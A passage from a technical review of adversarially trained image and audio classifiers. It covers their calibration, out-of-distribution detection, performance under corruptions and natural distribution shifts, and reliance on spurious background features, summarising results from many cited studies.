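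It follows from this formula that an adversarially trained network's output has at least as much entropy as a standard network's, a result Ledda and colleagues call Theorem IV.1. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when every class has the same probability.

The proof treats β as a fixed number, but it depends on the network, and adversarial training is meant to reduce it. If training succeeded completely, β would be zero and the formula would give α = z again. In this model, a network is underconfident because it is still partly vulnerable. Real robust networks are vulnerable enough for this to matter. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still mislabels about half of the test images under PGD. It is trained on attacked images and often gets them wrong, so we should expect it to be less confident than its clean accuracy would justify.

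The formula may also help explain why ℓ2-robust networks are better calibrated. The usual ℓ2 budget allows much smaller changes, measured in Euclidean length, than the usual ℓ∞ budget. If weaker attacks during training lower confidence less, ℓ2 training might roughly cancel out a standard network's overconfidence, while ℓ∞ training lowers confidence too much. Temperature scaling can also calibrate a network, so there is no need to rely on this coincidence.

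Ledda and colleagues focused mainly on attacks on a network's confidence, which need not change its predicted label. An attacker could make a network uncertain about every patient, so that doctors had too many cases to check, or make it confident about a doubtful case so that no doctor looked at it. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects against both attacks. With two classes, a network is most uncertain at the boundary between them, and robust training makes that boundary harder to reach. Robust networks also start with lower confidence, so an attacker has to raise it further to reach a given level.

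They tested 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks, all robust models from RobustBench. They attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD, once to raise the network's uncertainty as far as possible and once to lower it. From the range between these extremes, they conclude that robust networks' confidence is harder to manipulate, even though the networks have no special defence against such attacks. But the networks are protected against false confidence partly because they are underconfident. If the hospital corrected that underconfidence with a T below 1, it would also raise the confidence an attacker could reach.

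A more recent proposal is to correct the underconfidence during training. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) search for small changes to an image that leave the network's label correct but lower its confidence as much as possible. In their example, a standard ResNet-50 recognised a photo of a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. An ordinary attack changed the label to another breed with 76% confidence, while their attack kept the label "Samoyed" but lowered the confidence to 2.3%. They suggest training on both kinds of altered image to make a network robust and well calibrated. This is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet that it works, because the preprint's tables comparing the training methods are still blank.

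### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on CIFAR-10 has to choose one of its ten labels even for a picture of a house number. Ideally its confidence would be low, so that a user could reject the answer. Researchers call recognizing such unfamiliar images out-of-distribution detection. They often measure it with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one.

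Robust networks are less confident, but lower confidence alone does not make them better at detecting unfamiliar images, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If a network's confidence falls from 99% to 70% on familiar images and from 90% to 60% on unfamiliar ones, detection is no better than before. Robust training helps only if it lowers confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

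Croce and colleagues tested how well networks could tell CIFAR-10 images from three sets of unfamiliar ones: CIFAR-100 photos, house numbers and textures. The ℓ∞-robust networks were generally worse at this than the standard network, while the ℓ2-robust networks were about as good. Extra training data could improve detection for standard networks, but it didn't help robust ones as much. An earlier study by Song, Sehwag and colleagues also found that adversarial training made detection worse.

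Croce and colleagues don't explain the decline, but the underconfidence of ℓ∞-robust networks may contribute to it. A standard network has very high confidence on most familiar images, so an unfamiliar image stands out even if its confidence is only slightly lower. If a robust network's confidence on familiar images ranges from low to high, as it did for the ordinary robust PreActResNet-18, many of those images will have confidence as low as that of unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling would do little to reduce this overlap, because it mostly moves the confidence values up or down together.

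Local robustness also guarantees nothing about inputs this far from the training images. Nearly all of these robust networks use ReLUs, and far enough from the training data in any direction, a ReLU network's class scores change linearly with distance. The gap between the top two scores therefore usually keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100% whether or not the prediction is correct. Training on small perturbations of familiar images doesn't prevent this.

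One way around the problem is to train on unfamiliar images too. Augustin, Meinke and Hein did this in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), with a method called RATIO. It combines ordinary adversarial training on familiar images with training that aims to keep confidence low on unfamiliar ones, even after an attacker has tried to raise it. Otherwise, an attacker could disguise an unfamiliar image as a familiar one by adding a small perturbation. In Croce and colleagues' comparison, the RATIO network detected unfamiliar images better than the standard network and the other ℓ2-robust ones.

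Since the other ℓ2-robust networks had no such advantage, RATIO's success probably comes from its training on unfamiliar images rather than from robustness around familiar ones. Comparing RATIO with a standard network trained on the same unfamiliar images would show whether robustness adds anything.

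## Do robust networks cope better with corrupted or unfamiliar data?

A deployed network often has to classify familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog. It can't reject all such pictures, so it has to label them correctly. Robust networks do this better than standard ones when the pictures are noisy or blurred, but often worse when they are foggy. On new sets of ordinary photographs, robust networks mostly do no better than their clean accuracy would predict.

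Researchers test several kinds of distribution shift. Synthetic corruptions add noise, blur or artificial weather to ordinary test images. Resampled test sets contain new photos collected in the same way as the old ones. A change of domain, such as from photos to paintings, is usually a larger shift. Some shifts also break a spurious correlation, for example when an aeroplane appears without blue sky.

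### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes such as JPEG compression. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet.

Croce and colleagues saw networks that were more robust do better on three shifted datasets: CIFAR-10-C, the resampled test set CIFAR-10.1, and CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source. On CIFAR-10-C, robust networks also tended to do much better than the standard network, and ℓ2-robust networks gained the most.

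Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that the gains vary greatly between corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, they compared three networks with the same architecture: one trained normally, one trained on images with random Gaussian noise, and one trained adversarially. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the five severities.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial |
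|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and 23 on glass blur, but lowered it by 17 on fog. It also lowered accuracy by 5 points on images with altered contrast and by 9 on clean images. Fog was the only corruption on which accuracy fell by more than it did on clean images.

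Averaging over severities can hide larger losses. In an earlier comparison that Yin and colleagues cite, adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another can vanish when a shift becomes slightly stronger.

Whether the robust network did better overall depends on how the results are summarized. Its average accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher than the standard network's. But it was 8% worse by mean corruption error, which researchers often use and which divides a network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error before averaging. In fog, the robust network's error was 27.4% and the standard network's was 10.0%, a ratio of 2.7. On glass blur, their errors were 19.8% and 43.2%, a ratio of 0.46. The loss in fog therefore outweighs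 the gain on glass blur under this measure, even though the gain is larger in percentage points.

### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and make up the fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so the noise mainly obscures fine detail. Many kinds of blur remove that detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies. If robust training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, it should help with noise and blur but hurt in fog.

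To test this, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each wave scaled to a Euclidean length of 4, and measured the error at each frequency. The standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The robust network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the robust one.

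They also trained a network without attacks, using a filter to remove high frequencies from its input. It scored 87.7% on glass blur and 74.5% on shot noise, both better than the standard network, but only 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on changed contrast. Its average of 83.0% was higher than the adversarially trained network's. A network can therefore get much of this benefit by ignoring fine detail, without becoming robust to attacks.

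However, high frequencies contain useful information. An ImageNet network given only high-frequency detail, which is nearly invisible to people, reached 50% accuracy. Yin and colleagues think this detail is related to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

The frequency account fails one important test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which contain most of the picture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and architecture as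 well as its training method.

### Choosing the budget

Many studies of corruptions used published robust networks trained with the usual budgets. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) instead varied the budget in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. Their standard ResNet-18 scored 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered this slightly, to 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 raised it to 82.7% while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. With larger budgets, the loss of clean accuracy also lowers accuracy on corrupted images.

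This may explain why ℓ2-robust networks, whose usual budget allows smaller changes in Euclidean length, did best on CIFAR-10-C in RobustBench. When Kireev and colleagues chose the best budget for each norm, the ℓ2 network led by only 0.7 points (83.4% against 82.7%). The network that handles corruptions best is therefore not the most robust one, and a network trained at 1/255 would probably do poorly on RobustBench's test at 8/255.

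Training with random noise can improve accuracy on corrupted images more than adversarial training does. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half of the training images, the network reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, more than with adversarial training. When they added it to every image, the network reached 80.5%. The difference arises because Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost always has nearly the same length, about 2.8 for a CIFAR-10 image when the standard deviation is 0.05 per pixel value. A network trained only on noisy images adapts to changes of that size and does worse on cleaner images. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it limits the loss for all changes up to the maximum allowed size.

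Training on Gaussian noise has an advantage on CIFAR-10-C because Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues compared results by corruption type, Gaussian training lowered accuracy on weather and digital corruptions, while ℓ2 adversarial training raised average accuracy on all four types. Accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions fell with both methods.

Training with a small budget also improved calibration on corrupted images. The expected calibration error was 16.6% for the standard network and 10.8% for the network trained at 1/255. With temperature scaling applied to both, the errors were 11.3% and 6.7%. Unlike the benefits on clean images, this one can't be obtained by simple rescaling alone.

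The evidence for larger images is weaker. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kireev and colleagues' best robust network scored 48.4% on corrupted images, compared with 47.5% for the standard one. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on images with added fog or altered contrast. This may be partly because the networks in that study weren't tuned for corruptions.

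Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) report a far larger gain in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, where ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 15.0% to 36.3%. But their standard network did unusually badly, labelling only 33.7% of the brightened images correctly. Yin and colleagues' standard network scored 69.8% on an uncompressed version of the same corruption, although the two networks' accuracies on clean images were only about two points apart (74.0% and 76.2%). Differences in architecture and compression seem too small to explain this gap, so the true benefit of adversarial training is probably much less than 21 points.

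### New photographs

To separate robustness from clean accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For each natural shift, they fitted a curve β to the models trained without any special robustness method. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the ordinary ones. They then define

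effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

Suppose standard models with 75% ordinary accuracy usually score 63% on the shifted images, and those with 60% usually score 45%. Suppose also that robust training lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 75% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 63% to 52%. The model's effective robustness is then 52 − 45 = 7 points, because it scores 7 points higher on the shifted images than standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually do. But its relative robustness, which is what Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy, is 52 − 63 = −11 points. A useful method should make both effective and relative robustness positive.

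Adversarially trained models showed a similar pattern on video. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on single frames with accuracy on the worst of the frames around each one. On one video dataset, the adversarially trained models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50s was −8.5. On the other, the figures were 4.9 and −0.7. Of the natural shifts in the study, this one comes closest to testing local robustness, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly.

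Adversarial training gave little or no consistent benefit on new collections of photographs. One of these collections was ImageNetV2, made by repeating the process that produced the original ImageNet test set. Across the models with non-standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions. Good performance on ImageNet-C, which tests synthetic corruptions, is therefore also a weak predictor of performance on new photographs.

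ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, was an exception. One adversarially trained model, which also had a component that filters noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it also did better than the standard model in absolute terms. This is a striking result for such a large change of domain, but it comes from one model, and the filter may have contributed.

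In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) measured how much of their ordinary accuracy ImageNet models keep under distribution shift. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 65% under synthetic shifts, compared with 47% for a standard ResNet-34. But its ordinary accuracy was 44%, against 73% for the ResNet-34, so it labelled fewer shifted images correctly (about 29% against 35%). Under natural shifts it kept 39%, slightly less than the ResNet-34's 42%. The only models that kept at least 90% under natural shifts were trained on hundreds of millions of images paired with text.

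### How far can a shift go?

Yi and colleagues proved that robustness limits the loss on shifted data if the shift is small, which gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. In the ℓ∞ version, this distance is at most r if the old and new images can be paired so that no pixel value differs by more than r within a pair.

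Suppose that worst-case changes of up to 2r alter the loss at the training images by at most a on average. Consider the highest expected loss on any distribution within a distance r of the original. With probability at least 1 − q, it differs from the training loss by at most

a + M · √((N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/q)) / n), where N = (2d)^(2D/r² + 1).

Here M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training images and d is the number of pixel values in an image. D is the largest possible sum of the differences between two images' pixel values. The second term has the same form as the one in Xu and Mannor's bound.

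A network must be robust to changes twice as large as the shift, so robustness at 8/255 would cover shifts of at most 4/255. Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 is more than six times that limit. Another version covers shifts that are small on average but may be large for some images. It requires robustness at 2r/a, which is 20r if a is 0.1.

The bound is of no practical use on CIFAR-10, even for tiny shifts. The total difference between a nearly black image and a nearly white one is close to 3,072, so with r = 4/255 the exponent in N is about 25 million. This makes N vastly larger than the 50,000 training images and puts the bound far above the largest possible loss. Increasing r makes N smaller but requires robustness over a larger region. If that region covers all the data, the network's output has to be almost the same for every image.

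Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't apply to distant shifts such as ImageNet-R, where most pixels change. Their theory therefore can't explain the large gain on ImageNet-R by the adversarially trained model in Taori and colleagues' study. It also can't explain most of the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, since common corruptions change an image far more than the training budgets allow. A change in the features that the network uses would explain these gains better.

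### Does robustness itself survive a shift?

A network that labels foggy images correctly may still be easy to fool with adversarial attacks on those images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the shifted CIFAR-10 datasets and found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on the shifted datasets.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a much larger scale, with 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, including corruptions and changes of background. It also includes threat shifts, in which the attacker uses a kind of perturbation that the model didn't train on. Robust accuracy fell sharply under shift, but it rose almost perfectly linearly with the model's robust accuracy on ordinary data.

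The ordinary leaderboard is therefore a good guide to which models will be most robust under shift, but not to how robust they will be. Li and colleagues used the trend to predict that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted data, and their tests supported the prediction. They also found that extra data, data augmentation, better architectures and some forms of regularization could help, especially against unfamiliar attacks.

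*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) looks more closely at such choices when training data are scarce. It compares 1,440 ways of adversarially fine-tuning pretrained networks, all with ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, and tests them on clean images, corruptions and attacks in three norms. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. Robust pretraining was clearly best only when fine-tuning had to use little compute. Every configuration used adversarial fine-tuning, so the comparison helps in choosing between robust networks but can't show whether they cope better with corruptions than standard ones.

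### Bird recordings

One of the clearest recent gains is in classifying bird sounds. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that mostly feature a single bird, then tested them on continuous recordings from microphones left outdoors. The test recordings contain overlapping calls and background noise, and were made with different equipment. The networks receive each sound as a spectrogram, an image that shows the strength of each pitch over time, so the usual attacks on images also work.

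The researchers tested two architectures on seven datasets and measured mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't. Adversarial training raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for one architecture and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other. The second architecture improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on a noisy dataset with many overlapping calls, but stayed at 0.68 on the dataset where it already scored highest. Gains tended to be larger on datasets with a larger estimated shift (a rank correlation of 0.43), though seven datasets are too few to establish a trend.

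These networks did better on shifted data in absolute terms, unlike most of the adversarially trained ImageNet models. One likely reason is that background noise and a change of microphone are closer to the corruptions that robust training helps with than a new collection of photographs is. Heinrich and colleagues also tuned the perturbation budget for performance under shift by testing on outdoor recordings from an eighth dataset, much as Kireev and colleagues tuned theirs for corruptions.

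The training method also differed. It kept the ordinary loss on clean recordings and added a penalty for changing the output under a one-step attack. It also trained against worst-case changes to the network's weights, as sharpness-aware minimization does. The standard networks were trained with neither the penalty nor the weight changes, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two produced the gain.

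Local robustness at the training budget can't explain the benefit, because the networks had almost none. They were trained with a budget of 0.1, but a ten-step PGD attack half that size left less than 1% of their performance. Under an attack of size 0.01, the better network kept 15%, compared with 3% for its standard counterpart. The benefit could come from robustness to very small changes, from the weight perturbations, or from training on more varied spectrograms. Training one network with only the weight perturbations and another with random noise instead of attacks would help separate these explanations.

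## Does robustness reduce reliance on misleading cues?

Photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a network can often recognise a duck by the water around it. The water is a spurious feature, because it accompanies the label without determining it, and the link between the two is called a spurious correlation. A network that relies on this link will do well on ducks in water but fail on ducks on grass. In most tests so far, training with ℓ2 attacks has increased reliance on spurious features, while training with ℓ∞ attacks has had mixed effects. Many researchers had expected robust networks to rely on these features less.

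### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They pasted photographed birds onto new backgrounds, and a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group:

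| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly. A standard ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on them reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images with the same mix of groups, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst.

They also trained a network with a strong penalty on the size of its weights. Its average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but its accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. With the penalty, the network could not fit every training image, and it failed to fit the rare ones, which contribute little to the average loss. Adversarial training also makes the training images harder to fit, so it could have a similar effect.

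### Why people expected robustness to help

Several researchers had argued that adversarial examples exist because networks rely on spurious features that an attacker can manipulate. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues fit this account, since they predict the label but mean nothing to people. Reliance on backgrounds also looked like a kind of adversarial weakness, because *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that adversarially chosen backgrounds could fool networks on 87.5% of images. If spurious features cause vulnerability, we might expect a network trained to resist attacks to use fewer of them.

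But this doesn't follow. Small perturbations don't remove cues such as a lake or the blue sky behind an aeroplane, so adversarial training doesn't teach a network to ignore them.

### How an attacker can make a spurious feature useful

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) goes further and argues that adversarial training can make a model use spurious features it would otherwise ignore. Its theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number y as the weighted sum θ · x of normally distributed features x. The spurious features are correlated with the core features, but only the core features determine y, so ordinary training with unlimited data would give the spurious features no weight.

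An attacker who changes x by δ changes the prediction by θ · δ. The worst-case squared error is

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (y − θ · (x + δ))² = (|y − θ · x| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The attack adds a penalty of ε‖θ‖_q to the size of the error, where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε, so the prediction moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of θ. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving the input in the direction of θ, which moves the prediction by ε times the Euclidean length of θ. An ℓ1 attacker's changes can total at most ε across all features, so the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

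Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and the two are always equal. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then give identical predictions on clean data, but they aren't equally easy to attack. The table shows how far an attacker can move the prediction per unit of budget. In the last three rows, the spurious feature is instead three times as large as the core feature, so a third of the weight on it gives the same prediction.

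| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scale: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal scale: (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Larger spurious feature: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger spurious feature: (0.1, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Larger spurious feature: (0, ⅓) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the features have equal scale, splitting the weight between them protects the model against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. It gives no protection against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change both features by the full budget. When the spurious feature is larger, ℓ∞ training also increases reliance on it. If it is three times as large as the core feature, the best weights against an ℓ∞ attack are (0, ⅓), which give the core feature no weight. The best weights against an ℓ2 attack are (0.1, 0.3), so 90% of the prediction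 comes from the spurious feature. If the spurious feature were instead a third of the size of the core feature, ℓ∞ training would give it no weight, but 10% of the prediction would still come from it after ℓ2 training.

Real spurious features don't match the core features perfectly, so using them increases the error on clean data. Moayeri and colleagues proved that the expected adversarial loss is

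0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the average squared error on clean data and the two constants are rounded. For example, suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and y is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Splitting the weight equally raises the clean squared error from 0.01 to 0.06. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, this isn't worth it, because the adversarial loss rises from 0.036 to 0.093. With a budget of 0.5, the adversarial loss falls from 0.340 to 0.323, so the model does better by using the spurious feature even though its clean error is six times as high.

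Moayeri and colleagues confirmed these patterns numerically with two core and three spurious features. Larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets made the model rely more on the spurious features, while ℓ∞ budgets did so only when the spurious features were scaled up. When they broke the correlations in the test data, models that used all the features were always more affected than models that used only the core ones.

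The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for a bird and its background, but less so for a bird's shape and colour, which share the same pixels. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it leaves out the problem Sagawa and colleagues found, where a network fits common groups at the expense of rare ones.

### Tests on twenty robust networks

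Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255). They compared each with a standard network of the same architecture on five datasets.

ObjectNet contains photos that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Robust networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than standard networks did. On ImageNet-C, where corruptions affect the object and background alike, the share was about the same for all networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that robust training does harm specifically when a shift breaks spurious correlations. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, which could hurt robust networks for other reasons. Less accurate standard networks might also keep a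 smaller share of their accuracy on ObjectNet. Comparing robust networks with standard ones of equal clean accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did for other shifts, would control for this.

Two of the datasets allow a more direct test, in which researchers add noise to either the object or the rest of the image. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced this test with RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photos in ten classes with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They define relative foreground sensitivity as

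(accuracy with a noisy background − accuracy with a noisy object) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, ā is 70% and the sensitivity is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. Without it, a network that tolerated noise everywhere would seem to pay little attention to the object.

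In that study, ℓ2-robust ResNets had much lower sensitivity than standard ones, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Robust ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the background was replaced with plain grey. Saliency maps made with GradCAM, a method that locates the regions behind a prediction, did not reveal this difference, because they overlapped with the objects about equally for all the kinds of network.

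*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) introduced the other dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Crowd workers judged whether the features a robust network used were part of the object. A similar measure, relative core sensitivity, averaged 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for adversarially trained ones.

ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds test how much a network relies on backgrounds by changing them. In ImageNet-9, each object appears on a background from another image of the same class, then on one from a random class. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from the first to the second. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on each network, then compared the network's accuracy on birds with usual and unusual backgrounds.

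| Dataset | ℓ2-robust networks | ℓ∞-robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Less sensitive to the object | Less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Less sensitive to core features | No such decrease |
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 had a larger gap than the standard network | 5 of 10 had a larger gap |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 had a larger gap | 6 of 10 had a larger gap |

On ImageNet-9, switching to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget. The gaps on both datasets mostly grew with the training budget. On RIVAL10, the later study found that sensitivity to the object fell as the ℓ2 budget rose, whereas the original study had found little effect from the budget.

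Lower clean accuracy could explain some of these results, since a network that is worse at recognising birds benefits more from using the background. But the ℓ2- and ℓ∞-robust networks had similar clean accuracy at corresponding budgets. The ResNet-50s with the largest budgets scored 56.1% (ℓ2) and 54.5% (ℓ∞), compared with 75.8% for the standard network. If low accuracy were the whole explanation, the two groups should have relied on backgrounds about equally. Instead, they differed in the way the linear theory predicts, which is the best evidence that the theory applies to real networks.

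The theory doesn't explain every result, however. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ training had no clear effect on Salient ImageNet-1M because the spurious features there have a smaller scale. With 1,000 classes, a small change may be enough to make a background match some wrong class. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the scale of any real feature. The theory can explain why ℓ∞ training would leave reliance on backgrounds unchanged, but not why, in some WideResNets, it made the background gap smaller than in the standard network.

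### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, collected real photos that contain a class's spurious feature but not the class itself, instead of using artificial noise or pasted backgrounds. For example, many ImageNet photos of hummingbirds include a bird feeder, so they collected photos of feeders and red flowers without hummingbirds. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photos for each of 100 classes. They score networks by AUROC, which here is the probability that a network gives a higher class probability to a photo of the class than to a photo with only the spurious feature.

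Two robust ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, while a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.851. All the other networks scored at least 0.748. Standard networks could therefore avoid many of the robust networks' mistakes.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of robust training. Neuhaus and colleagues found the cues by examining the robust network that scored 0.630, and also used it to help choose the photos. The other robust network was not used in the selection, but it may have similar weaknesses. The two robust networks also had a clean accuracy of only about 57%, compared with 81% for the standard ResNet-50, and more accurate networks tended to score higher on this test.

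### Spurious features can raise robust accuracy

If robust training rewards networks for using large spurious features, adding such a feature to the data should make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images. In the most extreme version, 95% of the images in five classes had a red tint and 95% of those in the other five had a green one. They trained standard ResNet-18s on images with different proportions of the two tints, then attacked each network on test images tinted in the same proportions.

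Networks trained with a stronger correlation between tint and class had higher accuracy under attack, and this gain was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so an attacker with that budget could hardly change it. On ImageNet-9, robust accuracy also usually rose more than clean accuracy when the natural background matched the class in both training and testing.

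*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports a related pattern for classes that networks can recognise from a few of the frequencies in an image. Under attack, networks were more accurate on these classes than on others. They were generally more accurate on them without an attack too, so part of the difference may be that these classes are easier.

Some of a network's robust accuracy on an ordinary test set can therefore come from backgrounds. A network might rise on a robustness leaderboard by relying more on them, and readers couldn't tell from its score, because backgrounds and labels are correlated in the same way in the test images as in the training images.

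### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible explanation for why ℓ∞ training sometimes reduces reliance on a spurious feature. They study a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. The core feature is normally distributed around a mean that always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has the same sign as the label with probability ζ, so ζ measures the strength of the bias. In Waterbirds, for example, ζ would be about 0.95.

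They also measure each feature's separability, which is how easily a classifier can tell its two clusters apart. For a feature that is a single number with mean ±μ and standard deviation s, the separability is m = μ²/s². A classifier using only that feature can pick the correct cluster 84% of the time when m = 1 and 98% of the time when m = 4.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights do. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure. They find the best linear classifier for the clean data, perturb every training example once to fool that classifier, and find the best linear classifier for the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature doesn't help.

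The ℓ2 perturbations generally made accuracy on the balanced data worse. The effect of ℓ∞ perturbations depended on the data:

| Strength of the bias | Easier feature | Effect of ℓ∞ perturbations on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Either | Often an improvement |
| Severe | Core | Can be an improvement |
| Severe | Spurious | Can be a loss |

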